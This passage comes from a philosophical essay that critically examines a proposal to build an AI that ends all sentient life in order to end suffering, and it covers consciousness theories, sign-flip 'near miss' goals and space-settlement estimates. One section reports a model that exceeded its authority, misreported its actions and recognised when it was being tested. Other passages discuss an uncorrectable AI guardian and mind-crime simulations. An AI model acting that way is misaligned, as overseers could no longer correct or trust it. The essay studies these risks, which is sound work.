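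Extinction seems to avoid these problems, because a world without sufferers scores zero whatever the weights are and however intensities compare. People who disagree about those comparisons could therefore give the machine the same target, which is a real advantage over asking it to reduce suffering by degrees. But the machine would still have to detect whether any sufferers remained. If its definition of a sufferer was too narrow, it would stop early and leave the remaining beings to suffer with nobody to help them. And if it relied on signs of suffering, it couldn't tell a world without sufferers from one in which the sufferers had stopped showing them.

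The weights would also matter again if complete success were uncertain or took a long time, because the machine would then have to compare different amounts of remaining suffering using the whole formula.

### Three theories of what feels

The proposal also requires a machine with no experiences. How anyone could check this depends on what makes something conscious, and the main theories disagree about that.

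According to functionalism, a state is painful because of what it does. Pain typically results from damage, takes over attention and drives a creature to escape. On this view, a machine whose states worked together in the right way would feel pain, whatever it was made of. A functionalist builder would therefore have to find out which organisation produces feeling and avoid it. That might be difficult if the same organisation is also useful. Sotala and Gloor suggest that evolution may have arrived at pain because it was the simplest way to guide behaviour, and engineers looking for a simple solution might arrive at it too.

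The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory ties consciousness to hardware instead. It assigns each physical system a number, called phi, for how much more the whole system constrains its own past and future states than its separate parts do. According to the theory, ordinary computers have very low phi whatever program they run, so a perfect simulation of a brain on one would feel almost nothing, but a chip wired like a brain might feel a great deal while running the same program. Critics object that the theory also implies that some simple grids of logic gates are conscious, though they do nothing intelligent.

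David Pearce has a different reason for thinking that digital computers cannot suffer. In a conversation that Raal (2025) published as *Happiness, Ethics, & Consciousness*, he argues roughly as follows:

1. Experience may be what physical stuff is like in itself, so even a single neuron may have a tiny flicker of it.
2. That doesn't explain how billions of flickers combine into one mind. The 330 million people in the United States communicate constantly, but almost nobody thinks the country has a mind of its own.
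3. Brains do combine, or "bind", their experiences. When binding partly fails, a person may see a lion in one place and then in another, but never see it move.
4. Pearce suspects that binding depends on quantum superposition, in which many neurons briefly form a single physical state.
5. Classical computers work only because their ones and zeros stay separate. The physical process that keeps them separate also prevents them from binding.
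6. So no program running on a classical computer could ever become a unified subject, however clever it was.

Step 4 is the weakest. Pearce admits that the brain seems too "warm, wet and noisy" for such short-lived superpositions to matter, and that people will take the idea seriously only if they already find binding deeply puzzling. He also says his view that digital machines feel nothing is a conjecture.

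Even if all six steps are right, they may not show that the machine would be free of pain. Raal asks whether pleasure and pain require binding. Pearce replies that a universe of tiny, separate "micropixels" of intense pleasure would be very different from one with large unified minds, but he doesn't deny that the micropixels would be pleasant. If pleasure can exist unbound, perhaps pain can too. A digital computer might then contain an enormous number of painful micropixels without containing anyone who suffers. Someone who wants to end all suffering would have to consider this possibility, though it is unclear whether it would matter morally.

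| View | What decides whether a machine feels anything | An AGI on ordinary computer chips |
|---|---|---|
| Functionalism | How its internal states work together | Could be sentient |
| Integrated information theory | The physical causal structure of its hardware | Almost no experience |
| Pearce's conjecture | Whether experience binds into a single subject | No unified subject, though perhaps unbound specks of experience |

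A builder could try to satisfy all three views by using only ordinary chips and avoiding any organisation of the system that functionalists suspect could produce sentience. This would be much better than relying on one theory, but it might rule out the designs that make general intelligence possible. The precautions would also cover only the machine that people built. A superintelligence might redesign its own hardware without keeping them.

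### What the evidence about present systems shows

Functionalists can at least look for consciousness in how a machine processes information. The psychologist Bernard Baars's global workspace theory holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised processes at once. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues reported a workspace-like structure in language models.

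This gives people who accept the theory a reason to take machine consciousness more seriously, but it does not establish that language models experience anything. The theory explains which information becomes conscious in humans, whom we already take to be conscious. A machine with a similar structure might share information just as effectively without experiencing anything. If integrated information theory is correct, a workspace in software makes no difference to whether a machine is conscious, because that depends only on the hardware. Even if the workspace were conscious, it might not be sentient.

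If the builders asked the machine whether it is sentient, its answer would also be poor evidence, whether it said yes or no. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing about feelings, and developers can train the same model to claim feelings or to deny them.

Even if experts are right that today's systems are unlikely to be sentient, that may not be enough assurance for a project meant to end suffering. If there is a 1 per cent chance that a machine can suffer and it makes ten billion copies of itself, the expected number of sufferers is a hundred million. Because the copies would all share the same design, probably none of them would suffer, but there is a 1 per cent chance that all ten billion could.

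### Could it understand what it was minimising?

Even if the builders could be certain that the machine felt nothing, Pearce's account of value suggests that they would face another problem, because the machine would lack access to the badness of agony. He holds that this badness is obvious to anyone in agony, and that people who deny agony is bad in itself lack access to it. If a sceptic could connect their brain to his, he says, they would feel how bad his suffering was and act accordingly. The superintelligence he hopes for would be sentient and able to explore many kinds of consciousness.

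Raal doesn't ask Pearce about a non-sentient machine assigned to end suffering, but Pearce's view implies that such a machine would know many facts about agony and miss the most important one. The doubt about its moral authority was about whether we should trust its judgement. Pearce's view raises the further doubt that the machine might not fully understand what its goal is about.

A non-sentient optimiser may not need to experience suffering to recognise it. A colour-blind technician with a good spectrometer can sort paints as accurately as anyone, but only because people who could see colours first established which wavelengths looked red. Human reports of suffering might similarly guide the machine well enough with people, and perhaps with other mammals. They would help least with insects, digital minds and creatures unlike anything on Earth, where the builders would also be least sure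 whom to count.

A sentient machine would have direct experience of suffering only if it could suffer, which its builders were trying to avoid. It might also generalise badly from its own case. Knowing what a headache feels like tells a person very little about whether a bee can have one.

### New sufferers as a means to an end

A non-sentient machine could still create large numbers of sentient beings. Sotala and Gloor describe several ways a superintelligence might find it useful to create beings that suffer.

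A superintelligence with a large task might cause suffering by building robots or programs to carry out parts of it and making them able to feel pain, if that was the most efficient way to control them. Humans evolved empathy because they had to live with one another, but a machine without rivals might have no such need. The workers might also have few positive emotions. Sotala and Gloor cite the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson's suggestion that negative emotions prompt specific responses, as fear makes an animal flee, while positive ones encourage play and exploration, which build skills and other resources for later. The specific responses would be more useful in obedient workers, and the machine might gain nothing from workers that developed resources of their own.

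A superintelligence could also cause suffering by running simulations. One trying to predict human behaviour might simulate people in enough detail to make them conscious, study them in various situations and then delete them. Nick Bostrom calls this "mind crime". It might also simulate the history of life on Earth to estimate how often intelligence evolves elsewhere, and so repeat hundreds of millions of years of wild animal suffering.

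These dangers are greatest with a machine that is indifferent to suffering. A machine built to minimise suffering would avoid causing its workers pain where it could, provided that its formula gave them some weight. If its builders had thought only of biological creatures, the workers would get no weight, and the machine would treat them exactly as an indifferent one would.

Even the right weights would not rule out using workers that suffer. Sotala and Gloor give the example of a superintelligence that follows classical utilitarianism and accepts Bostrom's estimate that each second of delay in settling space loses 10^14 potential lives. It might use suffering workers because developing painless ones would take too long. A suffering-minimiser could reason similarly. If a year's delay allowed 1,000 units of suffering, and workers that could feel pain would save that year but suffer 10 units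 themselves, using them would leave less suffering in total. And if the machine later ran simulations to predict where sentient life might evolve again, the most informative one might contain the suffering it was trying to prevent.

This risk is more serious if a short program can suffer, because a superintelligence might then unintentionally create trillions of suffering programs. If suffering requires something more specific, such as a particular kind of self-model, it would be easier to avoid.

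In 2021 Metzinger proposed a global moratorium, until 2050, on research that directly aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. The moratorium would not prohibit a machine that was certain to feel nothing, but anyone who wanted to build one would face pressure to explain how they could be certain.

The word "knowingly" is a weakness in the proposal because what it prohibits depends on which theory of consciousness a developer accepts. A developer who accepts Pearce's argument could build any digital system without knowingly risking that it would be conscious, while a strict functionalist might think that most advanced AI research should stop. The moratorium might also make it harder to agree on a theory. Sotala and Gloor recommend research into the biological and algorithmic basis of suffering, and some of that research might involve building systems that might be conscious.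 Metzinger could answer that scientists can learn a lot from brains and existing software, and that ignorance is a reason for caution. That is a fair defence of a ban on deliberate attempts to create consciousness, but it doesn't settle which other research should be banned for knowingly risking it.

### Almost the right goal

A near miss is a system whose goal is almost right, but whose small error produces a worse outcome than an unrelated goal would. The standard example of an unrelated goal is making paperclips. A machine with only that goal would be a disaster for humanity, but causing suffering would not be one of its goals. A machine that understood in detail what people care about could do much worse if it misapplied that understanding.

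Tomasik's simplest example is a machine with a perfect representation of human values, V, and an instruction to maximise V. A stray cosmic ray flips a sign, so the machine maximises −V instead and fills every galaxy it can reach with whatever people consider most terrible. Tomasik hopes the example is unrealistic, since error-correcting memory could deal with cosmic rays and independent teams could check one another's work for missing minus signs.

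But people do make errors of this kind. In 2016 an aide to John Podesta, who chaired Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, asked the campaign's IT staff about a suspicious email. Charles Delavan replied that it was "legitimate" when he meant to write "illegitimate", and hackers got into Podesta's account. Tomasik points out that a gibberish reply would have done no harm.

A less dramatic near miss could come from a machine that learns its values from people. Sotala and Gloor mention Victorians who opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because it might cause improper dreams, which they considered worse than the pain. A machine that gave too much weight to such values could cause a great deal of suffering while faithfully following a belief people once held.

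In another of Tomasik's examples, people ask a machine to fill the universe with happy minds, but its concept of happiness is slightly wrong, so it creates minds with severe depression or anxiety. A machine that only minimised suffering would have the advantage of avoiding this mistake, because it would have no reason to create minds for their own sake. But Tomasik thinks it would be just as vulnerable to a flipped sign in its goal as a machine that also valued happiness, since both would then aim for the worst possible outcome.

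He also explains why a reversed goal is especially dangerous for people who want less of something. Suppose the worst possible future contains 1 unit of suffering and the future we should otherwise expect contains a millionth of a unit. A machine that worked perfectly could prevent at most that millionth, while a machine with its goal reversed would create almost the whole unit. If p is the chance of a reversal, the expected suffering from building the machine is about p units, so building it increases expected suffering whenever p is greater than one in a million. Someone who wants more paperclips doesn't face this problem, because the future would otherwise contain hardly any paperclips for a reversed machine to eliminate.

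Tomasik calls this calculation simplistic. He thinks concern for suffering does good among people who can study these questions, but he is less sure that anyone should try to write it into an AGI.

One proposed precaution against a reversed goal would be hard to apply to a suffering-minimiser. Eliezer Yudkowsky suggests designing AI systems so that they never contain a full description of human values. A flipped sign in the system's goal would then be much less dangerous, because the system would lack the information it needed to find the outcomes we consider worse than death. But a suffering-minimiser has to recognise suffering to prevent it, and the better it could recognise suffering, the more precisely it could create it if its goal were reversed.

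Sotala and Gloor warn that if several superintelligences existed and one of them aimed to reduce suffering, the others might try to control it by creating suffering or threatening to. To prevent this, the builders would have to ensure either that the machine had no rivals or that it reliably ignored threats, so that nobody had a reason to make them.

### When 98 per cent is not enough

A less extreme example shows how reliable the machine would have to be. Suppose a suffering-minimiser leaves no suffering if it works and 10,000 units after a near miss, while an indifferent machine leaves 100 units. If the suffering-minimiser has a 2 per cent chance of a near miss and otherwise works, the expected suffering is 0.02 × 10,000 = 200 units, twice as much as with the indifferent machine. The expected suffering is the same for both machines when the chance of a near miss is 1 per cent.

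Trying harder to build the right machine can make things worse at first. Tomasik compares this to the Laffer curve, on which tax revenue is zero at a tax rate of 0 or 100 per cent and highest somewhere in between. Builders who know nothing about how to give a machine human values will miss by a wide margin, and perfect builders won't miss at all. The danger of a near miss is greatest among builders who are fairly good. With the same invented amounts of suffering, four groups of builders might get these results:

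| Builders' skill | Works (0) | Near miss (10,000) | Turns out indifferent (100) | Expected suffering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100 |
| Moderate | 50% | 5% | 45% | 545 |
| High | 98% | 2% | 0% | 200 |
| Very high | 99.5% | 0.5% | 0% | 50 |

The table depends on the assumption that an indifferent machine would cause only 100 units of suffering, and Reducing Suffering gives reasons to doubt this. An indifferent machine would have no objection to running simulations full of agony if they were useful, whereas many near misses might still preserve an aversion to the worst forms of torture. If the indifferent machine caused 300 units, the builders with a 2 per cent chance of a near miss would cause less suffering in expectation. Tomasik doesn't think near misses are obviously worse overall, though he worries that reversed goals could be bad enough to dominate the calculation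 even if they are very unlikely.

This shows that a project can be very likely to succeed and still be a bad bet for someone who cares only about suffering. It is not a reason to build an indifferent machine, which could also kill everyone.

### Only one attempt

Developers in late 2026 could not reliably keep their most capable systems within the limits they had set. OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model exceeded its authority in internal tests and did not always report its actions accurately, according to Rai (2026) in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. By late October, the company had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its AI agents (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). In November it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra (Bloomberg,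 *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). OpenAI found that the new model was close to the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports and showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested (quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*).

That last finding matters a great deal for a machine that people could use only once, because if a system can tell a test from the real thing, its good behaviour in the test is weaker evidence of how it will behave afterwards. Better methods may solve this problem, and the failures of one company's models don't show that nobody will ever build a reliable AGI. But those failures make it hard to justify assuming that the chance of a misfire is already below 1 per cent.

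Even if the system behaved the same way in tests as in actual use, builders would need about 300 independent trials without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate was below 1 per cent. They could not run these trials on the real task, because all sentient life can be ended only once. They could rehearse in a simulation, but this would not show how the machine treated beings that can suffer if the simulated beings felt nothing, and the builders would be committing mind crime if they did feel something.

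The builders could instead examine the machine's internal workings and show that it has the right goal before anyone switches it on, which would avoid the need for trials. They would then have to find how the machine represents suffering and show that this representation matches actual suffering in every kind of being the machine might encounter. They could do this only if they already knew how to recognise suffering themselves.

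## Whether extinction would lower total suffering

Even if the builders overcame all these difficulties and the machine did exactly what they intended, total suffering might fall only a little, or rise, depending on who disappeared and what happened afterwards.

| Outcome | Suffering that would end | Suffering that could remain or begin |
|---|---|---|
| Humans alone disappear | Human suffering, farming, and anything our descendants would have caused in space | Wild animals, perhaps in larger numbers than now |
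| All sentient life on Earth disappears | All suffering on Earth, for as long as nothing sentient returns | Whatever exists or evolves elsewhere |
| Sentient life later returns to Earth | Only the suffering that would have happened in the gap | New animals, and perhaps a new technological species |
| Sentient life exists elsewhere | Nothing beyond Earth | Suffering that nobody from Earth could relieve |

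These outcomes can overlap. Sentient life could return to Earth, or already exist on other planets, after either kind of extinction.

### If only humans disappeared

Human extinction would end farming. The forum essay *Human extinction's impact on non-human animals remains largely underexplored* predicts that predators would kill off most domestic animals, though dogs and horses might come to resemble their wild ancestors. Wild animals would then experience almost all the suffering left on Earth.

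Wild animals suffer from hunger, disease, parasites and predators, and most of them die very young. If a pair of frogs lays 10,000 eggs in a lifetime and the frog population stays the same size, on average only two of the young live long enough to replace their parents. Some of the others starve or are eaten while conscious. Writers on wild-animal suffering often infer that nature contains more misery than happiness, and that fewer wild animals would therefore mean less suffering.

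The discussion of *Most animals have bad lives* includes an objection to this inference. An insect that dies within days has little time to learn from pain, so evolution may have given it only brief, mild pains, and strong rewards for the few that survive and breed. A negative utilitarian, who counts only suffering, would ignore the rewards but would still have less reason to worry about insects if their pains are mild.

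Tomasik (2016), in *Humanity's Net Impact on Wild-Animal Suffering*, estimated how many insects people prevent from existing, mainly by changing the land they live on. Elsewhere he turned the result into a figure for a single birth. The whole calculation runs as follows:

1. About 10^18 insects are alive at any time.
2. Human activity has reduced their number by perhaps 10 per cent. That is 10^17 fewer insects, or 10^17 fewer "insect-years" in each calendar year.
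3. Dividing by 7 billion people gives about 1.4 × 10^7 insect-years prevented per person per year.
4. Most insects live for much less than a year, so one insect-year includes roughly ten painful deaths.
5. An American lives for about 79 years, and 1.4 × 10^7 × 10 × 79 is about 1.1 × 10^10.

If these numbers are right, one American birth prevents an average of about 11 billion insects from living and dying, though one extra person might have a much larger or smaller effect. For human extinction, the total in step 2 matters more. If everyone disappeared and nature fully recovered, Earth would have about 10^17 more insects at any time than it has now, which could increase total suffering.

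### How much an insect counts

If insects feel nothing, the 11 billion insect deaths involve no suffering. If they do feel something, the result depends on how much weight each insect gets. By number of neurons, a person counts for about 28 cows, and in Tomasik's rough figures a cow counts for about 100,000 insects. An insect would then get about one 2.8-millionth of the weight given to a person, and the 11 billion deaths would matter as much as about 4,000 equally painful human deaths. If an insect gets only a hundred-billionth of a person's weight, they would matter about as much as a tenth of one human death.

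Human extinction would also end the suffering of farmed animals, so Tomasik compares that suffering with the wild-animal suffering that people prevent. Which is greater depends on how suffering is counted.

| Method of counting | Suffering on farms | Wild-animal suffering prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Mammals and birds only, each counted equally | Equivalent to 48 billion wild mammals and birds | 50 billion wild mammals and birds |
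| Insects included, weighted by neurons | Equivalent to about 3 × 10^15 insects | 10^17 insects |
| Insects included, weighted by body mass | Equivalent to 7 × 10^16 insects, from cattle alone | 10^17 insects |

When counting only mammals and birds, Tomasik assumes that an animal on a farm suffers twice as much as one in the wild, and the two totals almost cancel out. When he weights insects by neurons, he assumes that farm animals suffer five times as much, on top of the difference in brain size, and insect suffering still outweighs theirs by about thirty to one. Weighting by body mass makes the totals similar again, though he thinks this gives insects too little weight.

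Fish could change the comparison too. *Human extinction's impact on non-human animals remains largely underexplored* cites research suggesting that fishing may have increased the number of fish, perhaps because people catch so many of the larger fish that eat smaller ones. If vertebrates suffer and insects don't, people probably cause more animal suffering than they prevent, and human extinction would lower the total on Earth.

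### Whether people really reduce animal numbers

The 10 per cent in step 2 is a cautious guess. Some recorded declines are much steeper. One index of invertebrate populations fell by 45 per cent in forty years, and the total weight of insects trapped in a German nature reserve was 78 per cent lower in 2013 than in 1989.

Tomasik explains why such figures may exaggerate the overall decline. An index that averages across species gives rare species as much weight as common ones. He borrows an example in which 5,000 lions fall to 4,500, 500 tigers to 100, and 50 bears to 5. The average decline is 60 per cent, but the total number of animals falls by only 17 per cent. The German traps caught mostly flying insects, so the numbers of mites, springtails and other small soil creatures may have stayed the same or increased.

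He also checks the guess against the loss of forest. Forests covered about 46 per cent of the world's land before industrialisation and cover 31 per cent now. If forest holds one and a half times as many insects per hectare as other land, the total has fallen from 0.46 × 1.5 + 0.54 = 1.23 to 0.31 × 1.5 + 0.69 = 1.155, a decline of about 6 per cent. Another study he cites found that changes in land use had reduced plant growth worldwide by about 5 per cent. These results support a modest decline, but neither is based on a direct count of insects. There seem to be no good estimates of whether numbers are rising or falling for the very smallest animals, such as dust mites and copepods (tiny crustaceans).

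Later writers have relied heavily on Tomasik's figures. The May 2025 blog post *Long-Run Human Impact On Wild Animal Suffering* started from the same 10^18 insects and 10 per cent decline and discussed how long the damage might last. After the extinction that killed the dinosaurs, marine ecosystems took about 2 million years to become stable again, and the number of species took about 10 million years to recover. If the activities of people now alive leave 1 per cent fewer insects for the next million years, they will prevent 10^18 × 0.01 × 10^6 = 10^22 insect-years.

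*Long-Run Human Impact On Wild Animal Suffering* attributed a trillion of these insect-years to each dollar given to GiveWell, which recommends charities that save lives cheaply. A reader pointed out that the trillion should apply to each life saved, because it comes from dividing 10^22 by roughly 10^10 people. Even the corrected figure is almost a thousand times Tomasik's estimate for an American lifetime.

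The new figure rests on a guess about the next million years. Mass extinctions tend to leave behind small, fast-breeding species, and a warmer climate may eventually support more insects. The author was only about 65 per cent confident that people reduce animal suffering in the long run. The figure is also of little use for judging human extinction, because much of the damage people have already done would persist even if they went extinct.

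### What our descendants might do in space

All these estimates concern one planet, and people may not stay on it. Tomasik (2011), in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, gives a probability of about 70 per cent that settling space would cause more suffering than it prevented. He mentions three ways in which settlers could multiply suffering, apart from the suffering programs that a superintelligence might run:

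- **Terraforming.** They could make other planets habitable and fill them with wildlife.
- **Seeding.** They could send out capsules of simple life, which might evolve into animals, because they think life is valuable in itself.
- **Simulation.** They could simulate wild nature for its beauty, with digital animals that feel pain.

Tomasik observes that people who propose creating new ecosystems almost always ignore the feelings of the animals that would live in them. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) warns that a misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from what people intended, could also colonise space and cause suffering on a cosmic scale.

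By a rough calculation, the effects of space settlement could quickly outweigh anything people do for insects on Earth. Let one unit be all the wild-animal suffering on Earth in a year. Reducing it by 10 per cent for 800 million years would prevent 0.1 × 800 million = 80 million units. *Wild animal welfare in the far future* puts the number of habitable planets in our galaxy at roughly 300 million. If settlers filled them all with wildlife as abundant as Earth's, they would add about 300 million units in a single year.

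Terraforming is unlikely, because it would take at least thousands of years, and Tomasik expects digital minds as capable as ours, which wouldn't need breathable air, to exist long before then. But digital minds could far outnumber animals. Life on a planet uses only a tiny fraction of its star's energy, and a civilisation that captured more of it could run vastly more minds. Total suffering would then rise unless very few of those minds suffered.

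Human survival may reduce suffering over the next century by reducing the number of insects, but over a million years it may lead to suffering on many planets. Someone could therefore accept all of Tomasik's numbers and conclude that human extinction would prevent far more suffering in the long run than it would add for animals in the short run.

### Why the net effect is so hard to calculate

Tomasik thinks it is extremely difficult to calculate how even one birth would affect total suffering, because the answer depends on several questions that could each reverse it:

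- **Does a larger population only bring the future forward?** If building an AGI takes a fixed number of years of human work, more people would finish it sooner. The number of human-years beforehand would stay the same, and so would the number of insects those people prevented. The extra birth would simply make space settlement start earlier.
- **Would the extra person change how settlers behave?** A slightly kinder civilisation could matter much more than a slightly later one. Children of parents who care about suffering might help to produce it.
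- **What would an AGI do to nature?** If it destroyed most of the biosphere, its early arrival would shorten the period in which wild animals suffered, whatever it did afterwards.
- **Do we live in a simulation?** If so, and if the simulation stops when space settlement begins, reaching that point sooner would mean less suffering.

Extinction is in one way easier to assess than a birth, because it would prevent settlement of space from Earth rather than delay it by a few days or years, unless a new species evolved here and settled space instead. But aliens might settle the same region. Tomasik compares the possibilities with invented numbers. Suppose settlers with human values would cause 0.5 units of suffering, while aliens would cause 1. Let P be the chance that aliens arrive later if nobody from Earth settles the region. If people were certain to keep control, settlement from Earth would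 lead to less expected suffering than extinction whenever P was above 0.5.

People might lose control, however. Let Q be the chance that a rogue AI or some other uncaring force takes over the settlement and causes 1 unit of suffering, as the aliens would. The expected suffering from Earth's settlement is then

Q × 1 + (1 − Q) × 0.5

If Q is 0.5, settlement from Earth causes less suffering only if P is above 0.75. Tomasik doubts that anyone can be that confident that aliens would come. He is also unsure that human settlers would cause less suffering than aliens, because humans would be more likely to create minds like ours, whose suffering we would recognise.

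An advocate of extinction can use this calculation, since it suggests that less suffering might occur if nobody left Earth. But it depends on estimates that even Tomasik is unsure of. He thinks there is about a 30 per cent chance that space settlement would prevent more suffering than it caused, and he encourages people who want to reduce suffering to try to make settlement more humane.

### If sentient life returned

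A machine that eliminated all sentient life on Earth would end the suffering of wild animals and prevent that of future settlers. How much suffering this prevented would depend on how long Earth remained without sentient life.

The Sun is slowly growing brighter and will eventually make Earth too hot for animals, but probably not for hundreds of millions of years. Tomasik puts the limit for multicellular life at about 800 million years from now, roughly as long as animals have existed. If animals as numerous as today's returned after 200 million years, they would suffer for the remaining 600 million, and extinction would have prevented only a quarter of the wild-animal suffering ahead.

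Nobody can give a reliable probability that sentience would evolve again, because Earth's history is the only example. Life existed here for billions of years before animals appeared, which suggests that some of the steps were slow or unlikely. If only microbes remained, sentience might take longer to evolve again than Earth has left. But consciousness may have evolved separately in different groups of animals. Tomasik takes this, and the apparent usefulness of consciousness for planning, as a sign that consciousness tends to evolve where there is intelligence.

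Much would therefore depend on what the machine left behind. A machine that ended only sentient life would leave plants, and also simple animals such as sponges if they feel nothing. Evolution would then start much further along than it did the first time. Ecosystems have repeatedly recovered from mass extinctions, and a recovery of 10 million years would take up only one-eightieth of the 800 million years that may remain. But those recoveries began with surviving animals that could probably already feel, so they don't show how long feeling would take to evolve again.

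The new animals might eventually include another technological species. It could farm other animals, invent worse forms of torture or spread through space, as people might have done. It could also be kinder than we are, but nobody from our time would be there to influence it.

### Rescue missions to other worlds

Extinction on Earth would not help beings that suffer elsewhere. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think our descendants might be able to help them. In an online discussion, *Transhumanism with Guest Speaker David Pearce*, Pearce says he hopes our descendants will send out "cosmic rescue-missions" if other planets within reach have ecosystems full of pain. He thinks it is a tragedy that nobody sent such a mission to Earth, where it could have prevented 540 million years of suffering.

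Tomasik replies that the ability to reach other worlds is also the ability to spread suffering to them:

- Nobody has found life beyond Earth, and most of what exists may be like bacteria or plants. We already know that Earth's animals can suffer.
- More planets could probably support life than already have it, and almost any planet could supply material for computers that simulate suffering animals.
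- Many people would want to leave alien habitats alone, and others would not want to pay for a rescue unless they could mine the planet.
- Sending capsules of simple life is easier than redesigning an ecosystem that evolved somewhere else.

The last point needs some qualification, because a capsule that arrives safely may still not lead to sentient animals. *Wild animal welfare in the far future* explains that the planet must not already have life, the microbes must survive and evolve into sentient animals, and nobody must use the planet for something else in the meantime. This evolution could take billions of years. A rescue would also be difficult, because the rescuers must find suffering, reach it, understand an unfamiliar biology and be willing to help.

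The value of rescue missions depends heavily on what kind of civilisation can send them. Tomasik's reply is convincing as a prediction about an ordinary human civilisation, but less so about one that had already carried out Pearce's programme on Earth. People who had spent centuries removing suffering from Earth's oceans would be unlikely to fill another planet with animals that eat each other alive.

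### A guardian with no successor

An advocate of extinction could answer both problems by proposing that the machine stand guard on Earth or travel through space forever, looking for suffering to end.

On Earth, the machine would have to watch every ocean, forest and patch of soil for hundreds of millions of years, and it would need a rule for when to act. If it waited until it was sure that a new kind of animal could suffer, some of them would already have suffered, and it would have to kill again. If it acted earlier, it would destroy creatures whose descendants might never have felt anything.

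The AGI would also have to keep itself and its goal intact while replacing all its parts many times. If the chance of a serious fault is the same every year, it must be below about one in 80 billion per year for the machine to have a 99 per cent chance of lasting 800 million years without one. Several copies could greatly reduce the risk by checking one another and correcting random errors, but they could not correct a mistake they had all inherited from the builders.

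A guardian that searched the universe would have no end point, whereas one that stayed on Earth could stop when the planet became uninhabitable. A signal takes about 100,000 years to cross our galaxy, so the guardian would have to be a vast number of machines, each acting for long periods without instructions from the others. Tomasik reports Caspar Oesterheld's suggestion that even an AI with no rivals on Earth might meet competitors from elsewhere. It might then hurry to build more powerful successors without being able to verify that they shared its goal, and the goal could change a little with each successor.

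The machine would also need energy, scientific knowledge and a huge workforce to expand, which would give it more opportunities to create beings that suffer. Tomasik grants that an AI that tries to minimise something might cause less suffering than other AIs that expand through space. This counts in the proposal's favour, provided the AI keeps the right goal.

This changes what the advocate is asking people to accept. R. N. Smart argued that his world-exploder was no tyrant, since nobody would be left to be miserable. A guardian, however, would have subjects, because it would decide the fate of every animal that evolved on Earth and, if it expanded, of every civilisation it met. Members of those civilisations might want to live as much as we do, and none would have agreed to its rule.

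Unlike human tyrants, who die and are sometimes overthrown, the guardian would have no natural lifespan, and its task would be to ensure that nobody who could object to it existed. If its definition of suffering was wrong, its victims would have nobody to ask to correct it. A guardian ordered to prevent all sentience would also end any new species that evolved to live on Pearce's gradients of bliss.

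The builders could let the machine revise its goal as it learned more. It might then correct their mistakes or reason its way into new ones, and no one would be there to tell which it had done. Fixing the goal permanently would prevent the machine from adding new mistakes to it, but would also preserve any the builders had made.

An advocate could avoid all of this by asking for a machine that acted once and then switched itself off, so that nobody would have to trust it for longer than the act took. But sentient life could then return to Earth, and any suffering elsewhere would continue. To prevent more of this suffering, the machine would have to stay in power longer and control more of the universe, with nobody able to correct it.

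## How to act among people who disagree

Almost nobody wants sentient life to end. Disagreement on this scale gives someone who thinks it should end reasons to hold back, even though majorities have been wrong before and being unpopular doesn't make a moral view false. The disagreement is some evidence that they have made a mistake, and it affects what would happen if they acted.

### Fairly sure, but not certain

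Suppose Anna is 80 per cent confident in negative utilitarianism and divides the other 20 per cent among views that condemn killing everyone. She has to decide whether to use the machine. When the risks are serious, people don't usually just follow the view they find most likely. A doctor who is 80 per cent sure that a patient isn't allergic to a drug will look for another one if a reaction could kill the patient.

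Many philosophers think Anna should consider how much is at stake on each view as well as how likely the view is to be true. If negative utilitarianism scores using the machine at +100 and the other views score it at −1,000, the expected score is

0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 1,000 = −120

and she should leave the machine alone.

An advocate can reply that these invented numbers give too little weight to suffering. If nothing can outweigh an hour of torture, preventing billions of such hours might deserve a score of a million. Even if Anna were only 1 per cent confident in negative utilitarianism, the sum would then be 0.01 × 1,000,000 − 0.99 × 1,000 = 9,010, which favours the machine. A view that gives suffering enough weight determines the result, however unlikely she thinks that view is.

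The stakes can also be enormous on views that condemn using the machine. A classical utilitarian can count 10^58 future lives against it, and someone who believes in an absolute ban on killing can call it infinitely wrong. Anna has no agreed way to convert one theory's units into another's, so she would end up following whichever theory assigned the highest stakes. Even a view that gives suffering overwhelming weight might condemn the attempt, because it would give the same weight to the suffering created by an attempt that narrowly failed.

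Anna could stop any one view from dominating by scoring the best available act under each view 1 and the worst 0. Suppose that under negative utilitarianism, using the machine scores 1, doing nothing scores 0, and working peacefully against suffering scores x, while under the other views the peaceful work scores 1 and the machine 0. If Anna is 80 per cent confident in negative utilitarianism, the machine's expected score is 0.8 and the peaceful work's is 0.8x + 0.2, which is higher whenever x is above 0.75. If she were 50 per cent confident, the peaceful work would score higher for any x above zero. Moral uncertainty is therefore a strong reason for restraint for someone who is torn, but it is a weaker reason if she is nearly convinced of negative utilitarianism and expects little from peaceful work.

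Anna also has reasons to be less confident in her own view. CLR's *Reasons to Be Nice to Other Value Systems* (2014) points out that with different genes and a different upbringing she would have held other people's values, and that she may yet come to hold them. What others believe is also some evidence of what she would believe if she were better informed, though existence bias, if it is real, weakens that evidence. But Anna may have biases of her own, perhaps from years of reading about torture. If she later changed her mind about peaceful work, she could stop doing it.

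### Twenty groups and one mistake

Anna may not be the only person who could decide. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a landowner, imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia, reportedly saying they could do little harm. Many other people could have introduced rabbits but hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, use this case to illustrate what they call the unilateralist's curse. When any one of several people can take a step that affects everyone, the decision falls to whoever has the most favourable opinion of it, and that person is likely to be overestimating its value. If each of N groups has an independent chance p of wrongly judging a harmful act to be good, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

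1 − (1 − p)^N

With a 5 per cent chance of error for each group, the risk grows quickly:

| Number of groups able to act | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 100 | 99% |

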